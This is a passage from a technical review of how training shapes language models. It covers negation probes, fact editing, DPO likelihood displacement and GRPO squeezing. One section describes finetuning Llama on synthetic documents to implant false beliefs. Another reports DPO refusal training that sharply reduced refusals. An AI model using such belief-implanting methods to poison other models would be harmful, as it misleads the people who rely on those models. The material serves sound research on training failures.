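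To measure what a model represents, Laubrock trained a probe, a linear classifier that predicts whether the statement is true from the network's vector at the end of the prompt. Laubrock took the vectors from a layer two thirds of the way through the network and tested the probe on statements it had not seen in training.

To measure the answers, Laubrock asked each model whether the statement was true or false and subtracted the log-probability of "False" from that of "True". Laubrock then calculated how well this difference separates true statements from false ones, and converted the AUC to d′ ("d prime"), a measure of sensitivity from psychology:

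d′ = √2 × z(AUC)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal distribution, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Guessing gives a d′ of 0, an AUC of 0.76 gives a d′ of 1, and a negative d′ means false statements tend to score higher than true ones. With 748 pairs, Laubrock's method caps d′ at 4.54, so a d′ of 4.54 means the ordering is perfect or nearly perfect. A general preference for one answer does not affect d′, because it shifts all scores equally.

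The probes reached 4.54 in all six base models. The answers were very different:

| Model | d′ of the base model's answers | d′ after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 3.80 |

A d′ of 0.80 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.71, so the OLMo 2 base model's answers contained only a little of the information the probe could find. The Apertus base model's AUC was about 0.27, worse than guessing. Both models answered "False" to almost every statement. The values for the two Gemma base models are less reliable because these models assigned only about a fifth to a quarter of their probability to "True" and "False" combined.

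Laubrock interprets the gap as a readout problem. On this view, the base models represent whether a negated statement is true, but some of them do not use this information in their answers until after post-training. The base models of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 already used it, so post-training is not always necessary for handling negation.

A probe's perfect accuracy on this set is weaker evidence than it seems. Every statement contains "not", so a statement is true exactly when the city is not in the country. A probe trained on these statements could therefore succeed by detecting mismatched pairs, without any information about the negation.

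Another of Laubrock's tests helps with this problem by training a probe on affirmative statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is in India", and applying it to negated ones. The probe learns to score matching city-country pairs as true. If the network combines the match with the negation in a single representation of truth, the probe should work on negated statements too. If the probe detects only the match, it should get nearly all of them wrong.

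In the OLMo 2 and Apertus base models, this probe had a d′ of −1.28 and −1.43, respectively, so it ordered true and false statements wrongly more than 80 percent of the time. After supervised finetuning, its d′ was 0.69 and 3.05. Before finetuning, negation therefore had little effect on a statement's position along the direction that separated true from false affirmative statements. These two base models may have failed partly because they did not combine the negation with the fact, and not only because they did not use the combined result.

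To find where the repair happens, Laubrock also copied vectors from the finetuned network into the base network while both processed the same prompt. In OLMo 2, replacing only the vectors for the words of the statement, at layer 12 of 32, produced 82 percent of the improvement. The base model's later layers could therefore already use a better representation of the statement. In Apertus, the same replacement never produced more than 23 percent, but replacing the vectors after the statement, where the prompt asks for a one-word answer, produced 96 percent at layer 10. "Repairing the readout" therefore describes Apertus better than OLMo 2.

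Post-training can also make a readout worse. When the same models judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text, the post-trained version was less sensitive than the base model in 14 of 18 comparisons, although probes could separate the two kinds of text well. So we cannot assume that post-training will make a model's answers reflect whatever the base model represents.

### Editing a fact and asking the negated question

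All these measurements used fixed models, so they do not show whether a statement and its negation become more probable together when a model changes. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* using fact editing, which rewrites selected weights so that a model gives a new answer to a particular question.

One edit changed a language model's stored fact about Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship to Syria. The edited model should complete "Leonardo DiCaprio is a citizen of" with "Syria", and "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with anything else. GPT-2 XL and the much larger Llama 2 7B both completed the negated prompt with "Syria" as well. Over many edits, the likelihood of the new answer after the negated prompt rose almost in proportion to its likelihood after the original prompt.

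Qin and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between the gradients of the original and negated facts, and found that it was very high. This supports the idea that the spillover comes from shared gradients. They used the gradient of the answer's probability instead of its log-probability, but this changes only the gradient's length, so it doesn't affect the cosine.

In their abstract and conclusion, Qin and colleagues associate the failures on negation with low gradient similarity, which contradicts their own measurements. Low similarity does fit another failure they studied. When they edited a fact in English or Chinese and asked about it in the other language, the similarity was mostly close to zero and the edit rarely carried over, though it should have. The failure on negation is the opposite, since the edit spreads where it shouldn't. Together, these results resemble the earlier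 invented example of a weak model, in which a sentence shared much more of its gradient with its negation than with its translation.

The evidence is only correlational, as Qin and colleagues acknowledge. Their editing methods may also exaggerate the effect, because they target what the network computes when it processes the subject's name. In an autoregressive model, that computation is identical in both queries, since "not" comes later. Ordinary training changes many more weights, and its effects on the two queries could in principle differ more.

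These edits taught the model an affirmative claim and also made a false denial of it more probable. Training on a denial should likewise make the claim more probable after a single small step, because the two sentences then affect each other equally, but not necessarily after many steps.

### False claims, doubtful sources and warnings

False claims in training data could affect a model less if it gave less weight to text that there was reason to distrust. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested two such reasons, neither of which was an explicit denial. They finetuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 artificial documents that treated a false claim as true, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. One claim was that bakers should bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The finetuned models applied such claims widely, for example when writing code for a smart oven.

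In one test, Slocum and colleagues varied how credible the documents looked by attributing the claims to well-known people and institutions, to invented ones, or to nobody. This made no clear difference to how strongly the model adopted the claim. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the effect somewhat, but also made the documents more generic. It mattered more that the documents were consistent with each other and stated the claim directly.

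In another test, the warning came after training, in a prompt stating that the model had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. This lowered its agreement with the implanted claims only slightly, except for some of the most implausible ones.

The model's answer could still depend on the form of the question. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used this law to solve physics problems, but labeled it false when asked to find the errors in a text. In a smaller Llama model, probes could distinguish most of the implanted falsehoods from true statements, but not the most plausible ones. Slocum and colleagues caution that a probe may detect some other peculiarity of the artificial documents, so this result does not prove that the model disbelieved the claims.

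Explicit denials could work better than doubtful sources at keeping a model from learning a claim, because the denial is part of the sentence and affects the prediction of the words after it. One could test this directly by training one copy of a model on documents that deny a claim and another on similar documents that don't mention it, then asking both whether the claim is true. If the first copy is more likely to answer yes, it has learned the claim from the denials.

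In a small, related test, Kassner and Schütze trained a new BERT model on an artificial language with equal numbers of sentences of the forms "x is good" and "x is not bad". For 30 percent of the subjects, the training text contained only affirmative or only negative sentences, and the model had to work out the missing ones. It correctly completed about 90 percent of the sentences it had trained on, but only about 20 percent of the missing ones.

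The low score suggests that the rarity of negation in ordinary text is not the whole problem, because negation was not rare in this language. But the model did equally badly on affirmative and negative sentences, so it may have had trouble with any kind of generalisation. The score also does not show how often the model filled a blank with the adjective that was negated in its training text.

When Kassner and Schütze finetuned this BERT to label sentences as true or false, it classified all the unseen sentences correctly. It learned something about "not" from these labels that it hadn't learned from predicting words.

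### Penalising the contradictory word

Ordinary training only raises the probability of words that appear in the text. Hosseini, Hjelm and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding by Understanding Not*, added an unlikelihood objective, which lowers the probability of a word that should not appear. They used a program to negate sentences from Wikipedia and gave BERT each original sentence followed by its negation, with a blank in place of a key word:

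"Humans have a rational soul. Humans do not have a rational …"

If p is the probability that BERT gives to "soul" in the blank, the loss is

−log(1 − p)

At a p of 0.9 the loss is about 2.30, and at 0.1 it is about 0.11, so training has a strong effect only when the contradictory word is probable. Hosseini and colleagues also included examples in which the second sentence was a copy of the first, so that training would not suppress "soul" in affirmative sentences. For these examples, a second loss kept the predictions close to those of the original BERT. Together, the two losses force the network to distinguish negated from affirmative contexts, as alternating steps did in the example with "The door is not open". Further training on unaltered Wikipedia text helped preserve the model's general abilities.

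They tested the model on the negated LAMA questions, where an error means that BERT's first choice is the answer to the original question:

| Source of the facts | Errors of the original BERT | Errors after unlikelihood training |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 8.6% | 2.1% |
| ConceptNet | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| T-REx | 21.4% | 11.9% |
| Google-RE | 3.8% | 1.1% |
| Average | 9.0% | 3.9% |

Accuracy on the original questions stayed about the same. The average error was low to begin with partly because BERT's first choice was right for only 10 to 29 percent of those questions, depending on the source. When it missed the answer to an original question, it was unlikely to give that answer to the negated one. On T-REx, where its accuracy was highest, more than half of the errors remained.

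The method needs an affirmative sentence as context for each negated one. "He did not advocate navigational improvements" may well be true, so penalising "improvements" is justified only if an earlier sentence says that he did advocate them. Without this context, the average error fell only to 8.1 percent, no better than the 8.0 percent that Hosseini and colleagues got from the second loss alone. The program that negated the sentences also made mistakes in about 6 percent of a checked sample.

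The same settings did not reduce errors in a larger model, BERT-large. A learning rate ten times as high reduced the average error rate from 9.2 to 7.7 percent, but it also reduced average accuracy on the original questions from 19.4 to 15.7 percent. On three tests of whether one sentence follows from another, unlikelihood training raised accuracy on negated examples by nine points in the test with the least training data, but by less than two points in the other two. Hosseini and colleagues suspect that the longer finetuning for the other two erased what the model had learned about negation.

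The penalty also does not determine which words gain the probability that the penalised word loses. After training, BERT's top completion of "Charles Nodier did not die in" changed from "Paris" to "vain", which is idiomatic but does not indicate where Nodier died. In preference training, a word with the wrong meaning can become more likely. For example, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can raise the probability of "Yes".

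### Making the two probabilities add up to 1

Asher and Bhar propose to remove the problem by calculation. If A is a statement, they require that

P(not A) = 1 − P(A)

String probabilities do not follow this rule, from which Asher and Bhar conclude that models inevitably make logical errors about negation. But string probabilities are not degrees of belief, so a model of text is not making an error when its probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to less than 1.

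Asher and Bhar's method takes probabilities from the model only for affirmative sentences and computes the values for their negations by subtracting from 1. If the model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" at 0.80, "Toulouse" at 0.15 and "Marseille" at 0.05, the values for "The capital of France is not" are 0.20, 0.85 and 0.95. These add up to 2, so they are not probabilities of competing next words. Asher and Bhar interpret them as measuring how many possible continuations each completion is consistent with.

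RoBERTa-large originally gave the same completion with and without negation in 1,038 of 2,926 pairs, but in none with the new method. The method guarantees this by reversing the order of the five most probable affirmative completions. When the least probable of the five is a bad fit, the result can be meaningless, as it was for 6 completions from RoBERTa-large and 162 from BERT-large.

A harder task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another when either or both contain a negation. Llama 2 7B, finetuned only on affirmative examples, was right 46 percent of the time. When Asher and Bhar used its judgements of affirmative sentences and derived the negated cases by rule, accuracy rose to 73 percent. Even with correct labels for all the affirmative cases, the rules gave the right answer only 96 percent of the time.

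The rules require an affirmative version of every negated sentence and the negation's scope, which is the part of the sentence it applies to. "A man with blue shoes was not sleeping" denies that the man was sleeping, not that he had blue shoes. Asher and Bhar supplied this information through annotations. On another dataset, accuracy was about ten points lower when they treated every negation as applying to the whole sentence. They evaluated the method mainly on single words and labels. Applying it to long answers would require identifying every negation and its scope.

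The calculation also does not change the network's weights. If training on "The bank is not insolvent" makes the model more confident in "The bank is insolvent", the rule will lower its confidence in the denial it was just trained on. Asher and Bhar avoid this case by finetuning only on affirmative sentences, but ordinary training text contains many denials.

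## Preference training: when two similar responses fall together

Ordinary training only raises the probability of the text it trains on, and similar texts often become more likely too. Preference training also lowers the probability of rejected responses. If a rejected response is similar to the preferred one, both can become less likely.

### A loss that rewards only the gap

A preference dataset contains prompts, each with a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. One way to use it is to train a reward model on the pairs and then apply reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains on the pairs directly. Its loss for one pair is

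−log σ(β × (gap − reference gap))

The gap is log P(y⁺ | x) − log P(y⁻ | x), and the reference gap is the same difference computed under a frozen model, usually a copy made before preference training began. The function σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^−u) maps any real number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a positive constant, often 0.1.

Only the difference between the two log-probabilities enters the loss. Suppose they start at −10 and −11. Two very different outcomes then give the same loss:

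| | Preferred | Rejected | Gap | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −10 | −11 | 1 | 0.69 |
| Preferred response rises | −9 | −24 | 15 | 0.22 |
| Both responses fall | −15 | −30 | 15 | 0.22 |

In the last row, the preferred response is about 400 times less probable than in the row above, but DPO does not favour either outcome.

Razin and colleagues call it likelihood displacement when training reduces the loss but also lowers the average log-probability of the preferred responses. Other responses must then gain probability. The displacement is benign if those responses are about as good as the preferred one, for instance because they paraphrase it, and catastrophic if they are much worse, for instance because they mean the opposite. In mathematics, where few answers are correct, almost any displacement is catastrophic, which may be why several groups have found that DPO lowered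 scores on mathematical benchmarks.

Preference datasets contain many pairs of similar responses. In UltraFeedback, a widely used collection, several language models answer the same prompt and GPT-4 picks the better answer. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) quotes a pair in which "Dan, the protagonist, got a coke out of the cooler" is preferred to "Dan got coke out of the cooler". In the same study, DPO also lowered the average log-probability of both preferred and rejected responses on test pairs, so the fall extends beyond the training pairs.

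### One prompt and one-word answers

Earlier work attributed likelihood displacement to limited model capacity, interference between many training examples, or the supervised finetuning that usually precedes DPO. Razin and colleagues tested whether any of these is necessary. They trained each model with DPO for 100 steps on a single prompt asking whether a statement is something the model would say, with one token as the preferred answer and another as the rejected one. They repeated this with ten prompts and discarded runs in which the loss ever rose.

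The preferred token lost a good deal of probability at some point in every setting. The table gives the largest fall between any two steps, and the net change from the start of training to step 100, both averaged over runs:

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Largest fall | Net change by step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | +0.18 |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | no clear gain |
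| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | +0.71 |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | +0.84 |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | no clear gain |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | +0.86 |

The most alarming result came from training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never". After five steps, "Yes" had gained 0.40 in probability on average and was among the three biggest gainers in all eight remaining runs. By step 25 this effect had passed, and most of the probability had moved to "no" and "No" with a space in front, which are separate tokens with the same meaning. Opposite answers also gained early in some runs with Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B, but less consistently.

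These details weaken the headline numbers. In four of the six settings, the preferred token's probability ended well above where it began, so its fall was a reversal partway through training. Razin and colleagues define displacement by comparing the model before and after training, so those four settings would not count as displacement at step 100. But if training had stopped after five steps, the model could have answered "Yes" where "No" was the preferred answer.

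The experiment shows that the preferred token can become less likely even without the conditions given in the earlier explanations. It used a single example, and the largest model had eight billion parameters. The preferred token's probability also fell when Razin and colleagues left out the supervised finetuning. Without it, the probability of "Yes" rose by 0.40 early in seven of Gemma-2B's ten runs, but OLMo-1B no longer favoured any opposite answers. With IPO, a related loss that aims for a gap of fixed size, the probability of "Yes" rose by 0.50 in OLMo-1B by step 25, and "no" later replaced it.

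### How "Yes" can gain from a contest between "No" and "Never"

When the preferred response y⁺ and the rejected response y⁻ are single tokens, a DPO step moves the hidden embedding along the difference between their unembeddings, W(y⁺) − W(y⁻). It also adds a multiple of the hidden embedding to the preferred token's unembedding and subtracts the same multiple from the rejected token's.

A constructed example shows what the movement of the hidden embedding can do by itself. Let the unembeddings be:

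- No: (−1, 1)
- Never: (−1.2, 1)
- Yes: (1, 1)

"Never" is like "No" but lies slightly further from "Yes". The difference between "No" and "Never" is (0.2, 0), which points towards "Yes". If the hidden embedding moves by this amount, the score of each token changes by the inner product of its unembedding with (0.2, 0):

- No: −0.2
- Never: −0.24
- Yes: +0.2

The gap between "No" and "Never" has improved by 0.04, as the loss demands, but "No" has fallen and "Yes" has risen. Suppose the first coordinate of the hidden embedding starts at −1 and the model takes ten such steps:

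| Steps | P(No) | P(Never) | P(Yes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.80 |

After ten steps the model prefers "No" to "Never", but it answers "Yes" 80 percent of the time. The log-probability gap between "No" and "Never" has grown by only 0.4. With a β of 0.1, that lowers the loss only from 0.69 to 0.67, so DPO keeps pushing the gap wider almost as strongly as before.

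Razin and colleagues show that, in general, the preferred token's probability falls more when its unembedding has a large inner product with the rejected token's, and when other probable tokens have unembeddings that point along the preferred unembedding minus the rejected one. The tokens whose unembeddings have the largest inner product with this difference gain the most. Two similar unembeddings largely cancel when subtracted, and what remains may have little to do with the meaning they share. For "No" and "Never" in Gemma-2B, the component of the difference parallel to the unembedding of "No" had length 0.16, and the perpendicular component had length 3.14. Token entanglement, one proposed explanation of subliminal learning, relies on the same geometry.

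The example leaves out the changes to the unembeddings, which raise the score of "No" by the squared length of the hidden embedding. That is at least 1 at the start of the example, so it would outweigh the fall of 0.2. The outcome depends on scale, though. If we made every unembedding ten times as long and the hidden embedding a tenth as long, the starting probabilities would stay the same, but the fall would be a hundred times as large and the rise a hundredth as large, so "No" would fall overall.

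### A score for finding harmful pairs

For longer responses, gradient similarity gives a simple condition. A DPO step moves the weights along g(y⁺) − g(y⁻), the difference between the gradients of the two log-probabilities. A small step on one pair therefore changes the log-probability of its preferred response in proportion to

|g(y⁺)|² − g(y⁺) · g(y⁻)

The preferred response's probability falls if the second term is larger than the first. This can't happen if the two gradients have equal length, because their cosine is at most 1. With a cosine of 0.9, it happens when the rejected response's gradient is more than 1.11 times as long as the preferred one's.

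Computing these gradients for every pair in a large dataset is expensive. Razin and colleagues derived a cheaper substitute from the hidden embeddings, which they call the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES. Let S⁺ be the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the preferred response, and S⁻ the corresponding sum for the rejected one. Then

CHES = S⁺ · S⁻ − |S⁺|²

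The first term represents how much pushing down the rejected response also pulls down the preferred one. The second represents how much training on the preferred response pushes it up. If S⁺ is (2, 1) and S⁻ is (3, 1), the score is 7 − 5 = 2, which predicts that the preferred response's probability will fall. If S⁻ is (1, −1) instead, the score is 1 − 5 = −4, which predicts a rise.

The derivation treats each hidden embedding as a parameter that can change independently of the others. The exact formula also multiplies each inner product between hidden embeddings by a coefficient between −2 and 2, which depends on the model's predictions. CHES sets all these coefficients to 1. This is a rough simplification, since on average a little over 69 percent of them were positive.

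Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES score and took 512 pairs from each of five points in the ranking, from lowest to highest. They then trained a fresh copy of the model on each group. In every model they tested, the probability of the preferred responses fell more (or rose less) the higher the group's score. It fell severely in the groups with the highest scores and rose in those with low scores. Results on a second dataset, AlpacaFarm, were similar.

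Two other measures of similarity failed the same test: edit distance, which is the number of changes needed to turn one response into the other, and the inner product of the hidden embeddings at the end of the two responses. Groups chosen by these measures mostly gained probability, however similar the responses were. Surface similarity is therefore a poor guide to which pairs fall together, at least in ordinary preference data, where most pairs differ by far more than a word or two.

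CHES partly reflects response length. Over 99 percent of the inner products between hidden embeddings in Llama-3-8B were positive, so a longer rejected response adds more positive terms to the score. High-scoring pairs often had a longer rejected response, and low-scoring pairs often had a longer preferred one. Razin and colleagues did not test length alone as a predictor, so we don't know how much of the score's success comes from length.

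### Refusal training that reduced refusals

The same problem can undermine safety training. Razin and colleagues tried to make Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests, refuse more of them. They used about 435 unsafe prompts from the SORRY-Bench benchmark and held out 15 percent for testing. Each model generated two responses to every prompt, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. If only one response was a refusal, it was marked as preferred. Otherwise, a reward model determined the preference.

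After one pass of DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5 to 54.8 percent in Gemma and from 74.4 to 33.4 percent in Llama. It fell similarly on the test prompts. The training aimed only to make the models refuse, so a trade-off with helpfulness cannot explain the result.

The likely cause is that both responses were refusals for more than 70 percent of the prompts. Training on such a pair teaches the model to prefer one refusal to another, much as the earlier runs taught it to prefer "No" to "Never". When both refusals lose probability, it can go to an answer that complies. Training only on pairs of two refusals, or only on pairs of two non-refusals, lowered the refusal rate about as much as training on the whole dataset.

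The size of the effect may be partly due to a high learning rate. Razin and colleagues chose the highest of five rates that still lowered the loss, 50 times the rate in their single-prompt runs. They also point out that many developers have used DPO successfully, and they do not claim that catastrophic displacement is common.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland offer a different explanation, based on the softmax. When training pushes down a token's probability, gradient descent lowers that token's logit and raises the logits of all other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities. The most likely of these therefore gets the largest boost.

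Suppose three tokens A, B and C have probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. We push C down with a step size of 1, holding the hidden embedding fixed at length 1. The logits change by +0.90, +0.08 and −0.98, and the new probabilities are about 0.959, 0.038 and 0.003. B loses more than half of its probability, and all the probability lost by B and C goes to A. Pushing A down with the same step size instead would change the probabilities much less, to about 0.88, 0.09 and 0.02.

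This is the squeezing effect. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* proves that, in this setting, the probability of the rejected token always falls and the probability of the most likely remaining token always rises. The effect is stronger when the model is already confident and when the rejected token was already improbable. DPO strengthens the effect because it keeps lowering the probability of rejected responses that it has already made improbable.

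To look for squeezing in real models, Ren and Sutherland ran supervised finetuning for ten passes and then switched to DPO at the same learning rate. Almost every response they tracked then lost probability much faster than before, including random ones unrelated to the training data. The exception was a sequence made of the model's top prediction at each position of the preferred response. Its probability rose steadily, as squeezing predicts, though the sequence isn't necessarily sensible text. Models in this state also tend to repeat themselves, and one example in the thesis thanks the user over and over.

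### Where the two explanations differ

Squeezing does not fully explain likelihood displacement, because DPO raises one response while lowering the other. Raising the preferred token lowers every other token's logit in proportion to that token's probability, and lowering the rejected token raises the other logits in the same proportion. If both pushes are equally strong and follow the same context, these side effects cancel. Preferring B to C in the example changes the logits by 0, +1 and −1, which gives probabilities of about 0.80, 0.19 and 0.01, so A no longer gains. Razin and colleagues prove that if the hidden embedding stays fixed, training on one prompt with single-token answers can never lower the preferred token's probability. Their single-prompt runs did lower it, so something else must have caused the drop, and they argue that it was the movement of the hidden embedding.

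*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* acknowledges the cancellation but argues that it is incomplete for longer responses. If one response begins "I think" and the other "I don't believe", they share a context only for the first token. After that, the two pushes act in different contexts, and squeezing can build up. A small simulation with a 16-token vocabulary and fixed hidden embeddings supports this. Training on random sequences as positive examples made the predicted distributions flatter, while adding equally strong negative examples made them more peaked.

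The two accounts differ on where the lost probability goes. If squeezing is responsible, it goes to the response that was already most likely under the model, regardless of its meaning. If the geometry of the embeddings is responsible, it can go to an unlikely response whose embedding happens to point in the right direction.

The two explanations also differ on which pairs do harm. If squeezing is the cause, harm comes from rejected responses that were improbable to begin with, such as those another model wrote. CHES instead predicts harm from pairs whose hidden embeddings are similar, whoever wrote them. The refusal experiment favours the CHES explanation, because the models trained on their own samples and still lost much of their tendency to refuse. But rejected responses become less probable during training, so squeezing could have contributed later on.

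The fall in the probability of random, unrelated responses fits squeezing better than it fits Razin and colleagues' theory. Their theory allows one training pair to lower the probability of the preferred response to another prompt, even when the two pairs do not contradict each other, but it does not predict that nearly all responses should become less likely. Both mechanisms may well operate at once. One could measure how much each contributes by choosing training pairs in which the similarity of the two responses and the starting probability of the rejected one vary independently.

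### Remedies

Filtering worked best in the refusal experiment. Razin and colleagues divided CHES by the lengths of the responses, to avoid selecting for length, and kept only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest scores, which was fewer than 20 pairs. Training on these pairs with DPO raised refusal rates above their starting point. Keeping up to 15 percent worked about as well, but the rates fell again when more pairs were kept. Pairs of one refusal and one non-refusal tended to have the lowest scores, so discarding every pair with two responses of the same kind might be nearly as effective and would not require computing CHES.

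Another remedy adds a supervised term, −λ log P(y⁺ | x), to the loss. This strengthens DPO's upward push on the preferred response without pushing the rejected one down any harder. It prevented the drop in refusals but raised refusal rates less than filtering did. DPO-Positive similarly gives the preferred response extra weight, but only while that response is less probable than it was at the start of training. It was designed for pairs that differ in a single token, where ordinary DPO lowers the probability of the words after the difference.

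DPO-Shift weakens the downward push instead. If Δ⁺ and Δ⁻ are the changes in the log-probabilities of the two responses relative to the reference model, the loss is

−log σ(β × (Δ⁺ − *f* Δ⁻))

where *f* lies between 0 and 1, and *f* = 1 gives ordinary DPO. Yang and colleagues proved that after one small step, the preferred response is more probable than under DPO if the gradients of the two responses have a positive inner product on average. They checked this for Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback, and the inner product was positive for 71.4 percent of the pairs. In most pairs, then, pushing the rejected response down does pull the preferred one down with it.

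The drawback is a smaller gap between the preferred and rejected responses, which the same calculation predicted for 81.7 percent of the pairs. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend keeping *f* close to 1. They report that DPO-Shift can beat DPO on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, and that it won consistently in direct comparisons they designed to show the benefit of making preferred responses more probable.

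Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, aim their remedy at squeezing. They reduce the downward push only for rejected responses that the model already finds improbable, using the weight

*w* = σ((*ℓ* − *ℓ*₀)/τ)

Here *ℓ* is the average log-probability per token of the rejected response, *ℓ*₀ is a threshold, and τ controls how sharply the weight falls when *ℓ* drops below *ℓ*₀. The method also begins with a gentler form of supervised finetuning. With a 72-billion-parameter model that handles images and text, ordinary DPO scored 71.1 on the benchmark MMMU, supervised finetuning scored 71.8, and the new method scored 74.6. On MMBench the scores were 84.9, 86.2 and 89.6, in the same order. These comparisons test both changes together, so they do not show how much the weight alone contributed.

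A rejected response can also be made more probable before DPO begins. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* describes a version of supervised finetuning that trains on both the preferred and the rejected responses. Two AI judges compared the resulting models with ones whose supervised stage had used only preferred responses:

| Passes of DPO | Win rate, judged by ChatGPT | Win rate, judged by Claude |
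|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 47% |
| 2 | 65% | 52% |
| 4 | 69% | 60% |
| 6 | 67% | 54% |

Training on worse responses was slightly harmful at first, but DPO then more than made up for it. The two judges disagree considerably about how much DPO helped. The method is also risky when the rejected responses contain dangerous material, because DPO may not fully undo what the model learned from them.

Training on the model's own samples should help for the same reason, since a model seldom generates responses to which it assigns very low probability. The thesis cites experiments in which DPO on fresh samples often outperformed DPO on a fixed dataset. It also discusses self-play finetuning, which treats the model's own responses as rejected and human-written answers as preferred. But using the model's own samples is not enough on its own. The refusal experiment used them, and two samples from one model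 are likely to be similar, which is the risk CHES is meant to detect.

### Penalising wrong answers in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers also raises the probability of some responses and lowers that of others. A common method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1. The model writes several responses to a question, and each gets a reward of 1 if its answer is correct and 0 if not. To get each response's weight, GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from the response's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight responses are correct, each correct one gets a weight of about +1.73 and each incorrect one about −0.58.

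The weight applies to every token of the response, including the correct steps in a failed solution. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* gives the example of counting the odd primes below 30. One response lists the primes correctly but miscounts them as 8 instead of 9. GRPO penalises the list along with the mistake, although correct solutions contain the same list.

To see how much this matters, Ren and coworkers sampled eight responses to each of 40 questions from the MATH benchmark, then took one unusually large training step. For most questions, the correct responses gained considerably more probability when the step left out the incorrect ones. The group uses the term "lazy likelihood displacement" for cases where correct responses gain too little probability or even lose some.

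They recommend keeping the incorrect responses, which also teach the model what to avoid. They score each token in an incorrect response by how much penalising it should lower the probability of the correct responses. The score multiplies two inner products, one between error signals and one between hidden embeddings. Razin and colleagues derived CHES from the same quantities. Tokens that score above a threshold receive a smaller penalty or none.

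This raised the average score on five mathematical benchmarks by 0.8 to 2.4 points over GRPO in all five settings tested, with models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. The gains are not very reliable, because the largest came almost entirely from one benchmark, on which the 3-billion-parameter model's score rose from 35.0 to 47.5. Ignoring incorrect responses altogether scored 39.8 in the setting where it was tested, below GRPO's 41.1.

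In *SPS*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026) connect squeezing to another weakness of GRPO. Training often improves a model's first attempt at a question much more than its chance of solving it at least once in many attempts. They measured this chance over 128 attempts (Pass@128). As they trained Qwen2.5-Math models on up to 10,000 questions, Pass@128 on a 2025 competition did not rise steadily. They attribute this to penalties on improbable responses, which concentrate probability on solutions that are already likely and leave less for alternatives that might succeed on harder questions.

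Their remedy, called steering probability squeezing, alternates GRPO with a stage in which the model imitates selected earlier responses of its own, especially improbable ones. These include incorrect responses, so the method resembles supervised finetuning on both members of a preference pair. It raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's Pass@128 on the competition benchmark BRUMO from 53.3 to 63.3, the result Huo and colleagues highlight among their five benchmarks.

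The improvement does not prove that squeezing caused the original problem. The weights in a GRPO group add up to zero, so the side effects of raising and lowering responses cancel at the first token, as they do in a DPO pair. Squeezing can therefore build up only after the responses diverge. Rewarding the correct solutions that a model already writes most often would also narrow its range, even without penalties. Imitating improbable responses would counteract either cause.
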